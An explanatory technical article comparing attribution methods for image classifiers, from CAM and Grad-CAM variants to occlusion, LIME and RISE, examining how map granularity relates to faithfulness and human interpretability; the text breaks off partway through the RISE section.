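# Granularity and human interpretability in attribution methods for image classifiers

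## What an attribution map shows, and what makes it fine or readable

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "owl". An attribution method assigns each part of the picture a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. These numbers form an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap laid over the picture. Engineers use such maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence.

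Attribution maps differ in granularity, which is how small their pieces are, and in readability, which is how well people can learn about the model from them. "Fine" and "interpretable" each have several meanings in this literature, and the common view that finer maps are less readable holds much better for some of these meanings than for others.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a 224 × 224-pixel colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue values of the pixels. A convolutional neural network passes these grids through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products, and usually replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The results form a new grid, with high values wherever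 the filter's pattern occurs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this grid an activation map, but it is also commonly called a feature map. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, one for each output channel.

Training adjusts the filters' weights until the scores are right on labelled examples. Early layers come to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to shapes and objects. The grids also shrink, and *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in ResNet-50, a widely used network, they go from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7. The network then averages each of the last feature maps into a single number and computes the class scores from these averages, as *CE-FAM* (2025) describes for standard classifiers. One complete run from pixels to scores is called a forward pass, and the number of forward passes is the usual measure of how much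 computation an explanation needs.

The averaging discards position. If a channel responds to wheels, its average is the same whether the wheel is on the left or right of the picture. So the scores don't show where the evidence was, and an attribution method has to recover that location.

Feature maps show where each channel is active, but not how much that activity contributed to the score for a particular class. For example, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a network to name the LEGO bricks visible in a pile, and found that most maps in its last convolutional layer were active on bricks while a minority were active on the background.

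### Dividing the image into units

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) defines an attribution map in the standard way, as a grid of numbers with the same height and width as the image, computed for one chosen class. Although the grid has a number at every pixel, the method that produced it may not be able to score each pixel separately. The smallest piece of the image that a method can score separately is its unit. Maps range from coarse, with a few large units, to fine, with many small ones.

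A 7 by 7 grid divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 square cells of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels each. A segmentation algorithm can instead divide the image into about 50 superpixels, which are connected groups of roughly 1,000 similar pixels. Each pixel can also be its own unit, which gives 50,176 units. The grid and the superpixels have almost the same granularity but differ in shape, because grid lines run straight through objects while superpixels are meant to follow their edges. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains how the popular SLIC algorithm creates superpixels. SLIC spreads cluster centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, using a combined measure of colour and distance.

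These sizes are realistic. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) used 32-by-32-pixel blocks as units on photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) used 50 SLIC superpixels for one of the methods they compared.

Three families of methods assign a value to each unit. Activation-based methods, such as Grad-CAM, add up a layer's feature maps, weighting each by its importance to the chosen class. Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME, hide parts of the image and record how the class score changes. Shapley-value methods, such as SHAP, treat the units as players in a cooperative game and divide the score among them.

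Perturbation-based methods mask a part of the image by replacing it with another value, such as grey, black or a blur. Each masked image requires another forward pass, but *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) points out that these methods need no access to the model's parameters.

### What "fine" can mean

*Feature CAM* (2024) lists the failure to produce fine-grained explanations among the drawbacks of perturbation-based methods, and credits the newest activation-based methods with exceptional localization. "Fine" clearly has more than one meaning, because this comparison doesn't match the size of the units each method can use. An ordinary Grad-CAM map of a ResNet-50 has 49 units, whereas a perturbation method can hide any piece of the image down to a single pixel, given enough time.

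"Fine" can refer to small units, which is what granularity means, or to smooth, high-resolution drawing. Software has to enlarge a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 to lay it over the picture. Most Grad-CAM programs do this by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of at most four nearby cell values. The weights depend only on the pixel's position. If $m$ is the vector of 49 cell values, the enlarged map is $Bm$, where $B$ is a matrix of 50,176 rows and 49 columns that is the same for every image and every network. Since all 50,176 pixel values can be computed from the 49 cell values, the enlarged map still contains only 49 independent values.

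Suppose two neighbouring cells, with centres 32 pixels apart, have values 0.2 and 0.8. The drawn value rises by about 0.019 per pixel between them. The network produced only the two cell values, and the software added the slope between them, which looks on the screen like evidence that fades gradually across an object.

Wall and colleagues warn that the choice of interpolation can bias how fine or precise a map seems to people. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each value across its whole cell, which makes the map blocky. They consider it arguably truer to the network's structure but less pleasant to look at. Smoother interpolation can distort the map. *TAB* (2024) found that cubic interpolation put peaks over image patches whose actual values were near zero. It studied the attention maps of vision-language models, which are a different kind of map but are enlarged in the same way.

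Laying a 7 by 7 map over an image also assumes that each cell reflects the pixels underneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this in *FAME* by altering an image in small steps until the activity at one position of the last feature map moved towards zero, then checking which pixels had changed. On a photograph of a bear, some positions in a ResNet-101 depended on a local part such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. On a profile face, positions in a shallow network depended on pixels close to their own patches, while in deeper networks positions at the top of the map depended on the centre of the face. These examples cover only a couple of images, and a gradient search finds the pixels that are easiest to exploit, which may not be all the pixels that matter. Still, the assumption looks doubtful for deep networks, and enlarging the map smoothly does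 not fix the problem.

People also call a map fine when its attribution is concentrated in a few small spots. That has little to do with unit size either, since a map with 49 cells can put all its attribution on one cell, and a map with 50,176 pixels can spread it over most of them. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) uses separate variables for the number of units, $d$, and the number that carry any attribution, $k$.

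A single method can be fine in one way and coarse in another. Zhang and Günther compute their own maps pixel by pixel and then blur them with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 7.7 pixels, so the units are as small as they can be and the drawing is deliberately soft. (A separate usage, found in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), concerns whether a map explains a broad class like "dog" or a narrow one like "husky".)

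### What "interpretable" can mean

The simplest way to test whether a map is interpretable is to ask people which of several maps they like best or trust most, which measures preference. Another way is to compare the map with regions that people have marked as relevant. This agreement is called plausibility, and a common score for it is intersection over union, which is the area that the map and the human outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A third way is to give people a task to do with the map and count how often they succeed.

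The map that best helps people name an object can differ from the one they find most interpretable, as it did in a user study by Prabhakaran and colleagues with 43 participants and 976 trials. In one task, people saw an image masked according to an attribution map and had to name the object. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM's maps, the highest of the four figures reported, and 89.7% of the time with the maps of MorphoSHAP, the study's own method. When people picked the most interpretable map from a side-by-side display, they chose Grad-CAM's 15.2% of the time and MorphoSHAP's 60.1% of the time. I would not rank the two methods on the two-point gap in naming accuracy, but the gap in preference is much larger and favors MorphoSHAP.

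The naming task is also a limited measure of understanding, because it measures only whether a person can recognise the uncovered part of the picture. A map that always uncovered the whole object would do well, whatever the classifier had used.

Plausibility scores depend mechanically on granularity. Suppose the object is a 40 by 40 square centred on a corner where four cells of the 7 by 7 grid meet. A blocky map scores best by highlighting all four cells. These cover 4,096 pixels, of which 1,600 belong to the object, so the map scores only 0.39 even though it has found the object.

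Faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what changes the model's output, is separate from all of these. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) cites a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in the horse pictures. A faithful map of that classifier highlights the watermark and barely overlaps with a human outline of the horse, and people comparing heatmaps might well prefer one that highlights the animal. But the watermark map is the useful one for an engineer looking for the fault. High plausibility counts in a map's favour only if the model reasons as people do, and that is usually in doubt.

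### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

Even a perfectly faithful map leaves the reader to infer which property of the highlighted region mattered. Longo and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult". The cue could be that the teeth are white or that the person is smiling. Dividing the teeth into smaller units does not settle which, because both explanations involve the same pixels.

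Bird classifiers raise the same difficulty. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for different species usually point to the head or upper body and look almost identical, although the species differ in colour, texture and form. Prabhakaran and colleagues use connected shapes as units and label each with a size and a geometric type, so an explanation can describe "a large elongated structure" as well as mark its location. The labels give some information about what matters at that location, but they would not separate whiteness from a smile. The researchers also concede that the method may work less well where a model relies on fine texture.

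### The supposed trade-off

Smaller units can locate evidence more exactly, but they give people more numbers to take in, require more forward passes, and are noisier to estimate. Hiding each unit once takes 49 masked images for the grid and 50,176 for the pixels.

Smaller regions help only down to a certain size. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) observes that a hidden patch is not local if it is too large and not meaningful if it is too small, since one pixel cannot cover a pattern. An eye, for example, is still visible when one of its pixels is hidden. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) likewise reports that coarse grids favour diffuse cues, while fine grids may catch localised ones but produce noise when the regions get too small.

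*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses superpixels because selecting individual pixels can leave highly fragmented regions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says that SHAP on raw pixels can look noisy or biologically implausible and requires a prohibitive amount of computation, while region-based versions remain tractable. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements of what people can read, but they agree.

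Karakaya and Ercetin make the best case that the conflict is real, at least for methods that work by masking. If $k$ of the $d$ units matter, there are $\binom{d}{k}$ candidate sets, and picking out the right one takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits of information. Each masked image supplies a limited number of bits, at most $C$. With $T$ masked images, reliable recovery therefore requires

$$T \cdot C > \log_2\binom{d}{k}.$$

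Below that line, no algorithm can recover the set reliably, however much computing power it has.

In the running case, picking out 5 of 49 cells takes about 21 bits, and picking out 5 of 50,176 pixels takes only about 71. But evidence that fills five cells covers 5,120 pixels, and picking out 5,120 of 50,176 pixels takes nearly 24,000 bits. Small units are therefore practical when the evidence is a few isolated pixels, but not when it is the size of a face.

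That last figure is too pessimistic for real images because it treats every set of 5,120 pixels as equally likely, whereas relevant pixels tend to sit together. A method that assumed neighbouring pixels have similar importance would need far fewer masked images, but it would lose some of the ability to tell neighbours apart, which is the reason for using small units.

One experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and replaced the trained network with a formula that summed the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and added random noise. With 300 masked images, the recovered map matched the true one well as long as there were far fewer than 150 superpixels. The match worsened rapidly as the number approached 300 and eventually dropped towards zero. In a related illustration with 800 masked images, about 60 superpixels were enough to find the face, but about 10,000 pixels were far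 too many. Real networks are harder to explain than this formula because they respond to combinations of units, which the theory counts as additional noise. The number of superpixels that still gives an accurate map could therefore well be lower for a real classifier.

In the LEGO comparison, Cian and colleagues wrote that choosing between faithfulness and interpretability "isn't a zero-sum game", because some methods do better than others on both. In the same sentence they called it a major trade-off. Both statements can be true, since the best methods may have to give up some of one to gain more of the other, while many other methods could still improve on both. Their argument is about faithfulness, though, and applies to granularity only by analogy.

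Their evidence is thin and measures only preference. Ten people answered ten questions each, choosing between a Grad-CAM map and a LIME map according to which made them trust the system more, and 80% of respondents favoured Grad-CAM. The classifier they were judging was also poor. Its binary accuracy was 84.71%, but a program that always answered "absent" would have been right on at least 88% of the labels, because no picture showed more than 10 of the 85 brick types. Nor has the preference for Grad-CAM proved general. Six years later, it did badly with the participants of Prabhakaran and colleagues, against different methods and on different images.

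A small simulation by Karakaya and Ercetin nonetheless supports the analogy. It had 12 units, two of them relevant, and at some query budgets an exhaustive search found the right pair while standard regressions of the kind LIME and SHAP use still often failed. Some of the noise in fine maps therefore comes from the estimator, and a better one could remove it without making the units larger. The bound also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which computes its 49 values from one forward pass and one backward pass (the run that computes gradients) and needs no masked images. The size of the feature map it starts from limits its granularity.

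## Making a map from the network's activations

Grad-CAM is based on a simpler method called class activation mapping, or CAM. Both add up the weighted feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, but they get the weights differently.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM works only on networks that compute the class scores directly from the averages of their last feature maps. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in the grid, and $w^c_k$ the weight the network learned between channel $k$ and class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the score for class $c$ is

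$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the same sum in a different order. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used the part in brackets as the attribution map. The map's cells average to the class score, so each cell's value is proportional to how much that position added to or subtracted from the score.

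Many networks end differently. VGG-16, for example, passes its last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and train the network further. This lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient at a cell is the rate at which the class score changes when the activation there changes slightly. The method has five steps:

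1. Run the image through the network and keep the last layer's feature maps and the raw score of the chosen class.
2. Run backward from that score to get the gradient at every cell of every channel.
3. Average the gradients within each channel. The average is the channel's weight.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the channels together.
5. Replace negative values with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

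As a formula, with ReLU standing for the replacement of negative values by zero, the map before enlargement is

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad \alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

In the original experiments on ImageNet, both methods drew a box around the region of the map with the highest values. When only the classifier's top guess counted, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had a localisation error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the converted network. When the top five counted, CAM did slightly better, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Grad-CAM therefore located objects about as well as CAM without changing the classifier.

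### What averaging the gradient loses

Averaging gives each channel a single weight for the whole picture, even if the channel matters in one place and not in another. Take a grid of two by two cells and two channels, with activations $A$ and gradients $G$:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&-0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

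The average gradients are 0.5 and −0.25, so Grad-CAM computes

$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The finished map has one hot cell, at the top left, even though channel 1 has a gradient of zero there. A cell contributes to the score only if its gradient and activation are both non-zero. If the network ends in a single fully connected layer, changing channel 1's activation at the top left from 4 to 0 would not change the score. The gradient of 2 at the bottom right means that channel 1's pattern would raise the score if it appeared there. The pattern is absent from that cell, but averaging the gradients across the map attributes the effect to the top left, where the pattern does appear.

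HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed as a replacement, skips the averaging. It multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and then adds the channels:

$$G^1\odot A^1+G^2\odot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a network with one final fully connected layer, the cells of this map add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Here the total is −0.5, and all of it comes from the bottom right.

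Dropping the negatives now leaves HiResCAM with a blank map. Grad-CAM's one positive cell appears in the hottest colour, because software usually rescales the map so that the largest value is 1. Neither picture shows that the bottom right counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, and found that localisation got worse without this step. Dropping them is reasonable for finding an object, but an engineer who wants to know why a score is low needs the negative evidence. To get it, Selvaraju and colleagues suggested reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. In the example, this correctly gives 0.5 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere.

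This kind of error cannot happen at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, because these networks average their last feature maps, which makes the gradient the same in every cell of a channel. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps in this case. The error can happen in VGG-16, and HiResCAM has no guarantee there, because several fully connected layers follow the last feature maps.

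To make the methods differ, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object outlined. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true cell-by-cell contributions in every class, but they overlapped the human outlines slightly more than HiResCAM's did. The average intersection over union was 31.8% for Grad-CAM against 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Crowd workers mostly judged Grad-CAM's maps larger and smoother. Grad-CAM's averaging seems to spread the map over more of the object than the classifier used, and people who judge maps by how well they cover the object will see this as an improvement.

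### Why the map is coarse and looks clean

The grid is coarse because of stride, the distance a filter moves between positions. A layer with a stride of 2 outputs half as many rows and columns as it receives. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring cells, have the same effect. Five halvings reduce an image 224 pixels wide to a grid 7 cells wide, with cells spaced 32 pixels apart. VGG-16 has only four halvings before its last convolutional layer, so its grid is 14 by 14, with cells 16 pixels apart.

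Zhou and colleagues found that this spacing matters for locating objects. The standard GoogLeNet, which has a 7 by 7 grid, had a localisation error of 49.34% when allowed five guesses. They removed some of its last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, and the error fell to 43.00%, even though the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They credited the finer grid, which is plausible, but the modified network also had a new convolutional layer and extra training.

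Grad-CAM maps look much cleaner than maps of the gradient at each pixel. A gradient carried back through every layer changes erratically from one pixel to the next, so its map resembles white noise. Grad-CAM avoids most of this by stopping at the last convolutional layer. It then averages the gradient within each channel, which removes any variation there, and adds hundreds of channels together, which evens out the differences between them. Finally, it sets negative values to zero and interpolates the map. The clean look therefore comes largely from the method, and a map that highlights the wrong place, as in the two-by-two example, would look just as clean.

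A cell's receptive field, the area of the image it can depend on, is much larger than the patch under the cell. A 3 by 3 filter takes in one extra cell on each side, so where cells are 16 pixels apart, each such layer widens the receptive field by 32 pixels. VGG-16 has three of these layers at its last resolution, which add 96 pixels to the 100 from earlier layers. A cell shown over a 16 by 16 patch can therefore depend on 196 by 196 pixels, about three quarters of the picture. Not all of those pixels need to matter, but Zhang and Günther used altered images to show that distant ones can, so the evidence behind a hot cell may lie outside that patch.

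### Earlier layers and LayerCAM

Using an earlier layer gives smaller units, because the grid is finer and the receptive fields are smaller. In a ResNet-50, the grid can be 14 by 14 or 28 by 28 cells. But channels in early layers respond to edges and textures, which occur in objects of every class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became significantly worse at separating classes as they moved to shallower layers of a ResNet.

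Averaging makes this worse. An edge channel may be active all over the picture while only the dog's edges affect the "dog" score, but with one weight for the whole channel, the sofa's edges are weighted the same as the dog's. The result about ResNets doesn't help here because it holds only for the last convolutional layer, and in earlier layers the gradient varies between cells.

LayerCAM deals with this by giving each cell its own weight. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, after setting negative gradients to zero:

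$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

In the two-by-two example, the LayerCAM map is blank, so it avoids Grad-CAM's false hot spot. LayerCAM users can also combine the fine detail of an early layer with the better class separation of a late one.

LayerCAM discards negative evidence earlier than Grad-CAM does, before positive and negative contributions from different channels can cancel. If one channel adds 3 to the score at a cell and another subtracts 3, HiResCAM gives that cell 0, while LayerCAM gives it 3. A LayerCAM map can therefore show strong support at a cell that had no net effect on the score.

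There is also a limit to how early a layer can usefully be. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM applied to the input image becomes an older method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. That method scores every pixel separately, but in practice its maps are too noisy to distinguish one class from another. As earlier layers are used, the maps gradually change from coarse and class-specific to fine and very little dependent on the class.

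### Changing the channel weights

Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM keep the grid of the last layer and change only the weight of each channel. They can move heat from one cell to another, but they don't make the cells smaller.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses Grad-CAM's poor performance on images with several objects of the same class. Its example has a grid of 80 cells and three channels, which respond to different parts or views of the object and are active over 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 wherever a channel is active. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient over the grid, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest region therefore gets less than a seventh of the heat of the largest and almost vanishes from the map.

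Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum. If the score passes through an exponential function first, the coefficient for a cell with gradient $g$ works out as

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{g^2}{2g^2+g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

In the 80-cell example, this formula gives channel weights of about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, apart from a common factor, so the small regions are now clearly visible. The calculation still takes one backward pass because the formula needs only powers of the ordinary gradient. Other scores involve true higher-order derivatives, which *FD-CAM* (2022) warns can be unstable to compute.

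Grad-CAM++ still produces the false hot spot in the two-by-two example. Channel 1 has a positive gradient at the bottom right, where the coefficient is 0.1, so the channel's weight is 0.2 and the top-left cell gets 0.8. Channel 2 has only negative gradients, so it contributes nothing. Grad-CAM++ corrects for the size of a region, but like Grad-CAM it applies one weight to the whole channel.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their own method, Grad-CAM++, with Grad-CAM on VGG-16. They multiplied each ImageNet picture by its map and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The average drop was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. Maps that leave more of the picture visible score better on this measure, and Grad-CAM++ maps tended to cover more of the object, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better weights.

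*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights each channel without using gradients. It enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the parts where the channel is active remain visible. It then runs the masked image through the network and uses the resulting class score to weight the channel.

This makes a channel's weight depend on the places where the channel is active, which should help with the kind of error in the two-by-two example. If the network does not use what is at the top left, an image that shows only the top left should get a low score. A channel that is active on both the object and the background still gets a single weight for both. The method is also much slower than Grad-CAM, because a layer with 512 channels takes 512 extra forward passes, where Grad-CAM takes one backward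 pass. The masked images may also look unlike any of the training images.

### Adding pixel detail with guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to combine a class-specific map with pixel-level detail. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that carries the gradient back to the pixels but lets only positive signals through at each layer. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues show a map for "tiger cat" in which the cat's stripes, ears and eyes are sharply outlined, while plain Grad-CAM shows only a warm-colored patch over the cat.

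The same paper points out that the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, so almost all the information about the class comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map. Within the region that Grad-CAM highlights, the pixel detail would be much the same for either class. The visible stripes therefore don't show that the network used them to recognise the cat.

Draelos and Carin cite two later studies that give more reason for doubt. In one, guided backpropagation partly reconstructed the input image. In the other, guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing maps after the researchers had randomised the network's weights. If the outlines in these maps remain after randomisation, they come largely from the input image and are weak evidence of what the classifier learned.

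The original experiments already gave slight evidence that the pixel detail adds little. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in score with each map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for guided Grad-CAM. Both correlations are low, and adding pixel detail barely changed them, although a test that covers whole patches isn't very sensitive to detail smaller than a patch.

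### Hand signs on a 14 by 14 grid

A coarse map can find the right region and still miss a lot, as a recent test on hand signs shows. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet, some of which differ only in the bend of one finger. They stopped shrinking the grid at 14 by 14 to preserve finger detail, so each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

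They checked the Grad-CAM maps on 200 test images with deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels from hottest to coldest and measure the area under the curve of the model's confidence. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.081, against 0.211 for pixels in random order. The insertion score, where higher is better, was 0.888, against 0.605. The hot regions clearly contained much of the evidence the model used. Random order is a weak baseline, though. The photographers centered their pictures on the hand, so a map that always highlighted the middle might also have beaten it.

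Grad-CAM++ produced tighter maps around the fingers but did worse on both the deletion test (0.110) and the insertion test (0.774). When the images were masked with the maps, the average confidence drop was 97.40% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71% for Grad-CAM, the reverse of the 2017 result on VGG-16. The Grad-CAM++ maps were smaller this time, so masking with them was bound to lower confidence more. The deletion and insertion scores are better evidence because they depend on the order of the pixels, not on how much of the image the map covers. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses the whole hand and that the sharper maps leave out context it uses.

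They also applied Grad-CAM at each of the network's four stages for three of the signs. The first-stage maps, with a 56 by 56 grid, highlighted edges everywhere, and the second-stage maps began to separate the hand from the background. The third-stage maps had sharp peaks on individual fingers, but these peaks merged into one region in the fourth-stage maps. Ahmed and Syfullah link the sharper third-stage maps to resolution, but both stages have 14 by 14 grids. A more likely explanation is that the fourth stage's extra layers mix information from neighbouring cells.

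The coarse grid limited how well Ahmed and Syfullah could explain the network's mistakes. The network got 40 of the 1,103 test images wrong, and for five of these they compared the map for the correct sign with the map for the predicted sign. Both maps highlighted the same hand in all five cases. In the most frequent confusion, both covered the same fist and thumb, and the grid was too coarse to resolve the difference between the two signs. The maps could rule out a distracting background as the cause, but they couldn't identify the finger position that led to the error. Ahmed and Syfullah recommend larger input images or a finer feature grid, either of which would require training a new classifier.

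## Making a map by hiding parts of the image

A Grad-CAM map cannot be finer than the feature map it starts from. Perturbation-based methods don't have this limit, because the user chooses which parts of the picture to hide. The user also has to choose what to replace the hidden parts with.

Occlusion hides one patch at a time. LIME and RISE hide random combinations of regions, and extremal perturbation searches for the best region to keep.

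### Sliding a patch over the picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball visible, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel.

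The unit of an occlusion map is the patch, even when the map looks finer. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels that moved 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch has 21 by 21 positions if it stays inside the frame, so the map has 441 values. Each value still measures the effect of hiding 4,096 pixels, and neighbouring values come from patches that share seven eighths of their area.

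To get smaller units, the patch itself has to shrink. With square patches of width $w$ that don't overlap, a 224-pixel picture needs

$$1+\left(\frac{224}{w}\right)^2$$

forward passes, where the 1 is for the unmasked picture. That makes 50 passes for $w=32$, 197 for $w=16$, 785 for $w=8$ and 50,177 for single pixels. Halving the width roughly quadruples the cost.

### Why a small patch may change nothing

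Very small patches can also fail to change the score, because hiding one pixel leaves most patterns visible. Larger patches can have the same problem when the image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if at least one of the dog's eyes is visible and 0.1 if neither is. A patch that covers only one eye leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion with small patches gives both eyes a value of zero. A patch large enough to cover both would lower the score by 0.8. A blank area on a fine occlusion map can therefore mean that the classifier doesn't use that area, or that another area provides the same evidence.

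Hiding several units together can reveal such substitutes. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared ways of choosing masks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, with each picture divided into about 49 segments. They scored each map by hiding pixels from least to most important, then in the reverse order, and taking the difference in the classifier's average confidence. Hiding one segment at a time scored 13.3%. Fifty random combinations, which took about as much computation, scored 16.0% when they averaged the results as RISE does, and several thousand random combinations scored 25.6%. Most of the improvement from 13.3% to 25.6% came from using more masks, but combinations did somewhat better even with about the same number of masks.

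### LIME: a linear model over superpixels

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier's behaviour near one picture with a model simple enough to read. For images, it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into $d$ superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random set of superpixels hidden. Describe each copy by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, with 1 for a visible superpixel and 0 for a hidden one.
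3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the class score from $z'$, and give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Use the model's coefficient for each superpixel as its attribution.

If $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for a masked picture $z$, and $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ is the linear model, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

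The kernel $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the masked picture and the original $x$ grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most $K$ non-zero coefficients, with $K=10$ in their image example, because they didn't expect anyone to make sense of hundreds of contributing features. LIME therefore has two settings that affect readability, the size of the superpixels and the number it displays.

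The standard software differs from the original description. According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, it hides each superpixel with probability one half, makes 1,000 masked pictures by default, and replaces a hidden superpixel with its own mean colour. It also computes the kernel from the fraction $t$ of superpixels that are hidden:

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.25.$$

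A picture with half its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden gets 0.14. With 60 superpixels, about 95% of the random masks hide between 22 and 38 of them. The linear model is therefore only loosely "local", since it mostly describes the classifier's output on pictures that are about half hidden.

Some model behaviour also cannot be explained by any set of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent regions can explain the label.

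### RISE: averaging random smooth masks

RISE hides random combinations too, but it needs neither superpixels nor a regression. It defines the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average class score over all random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

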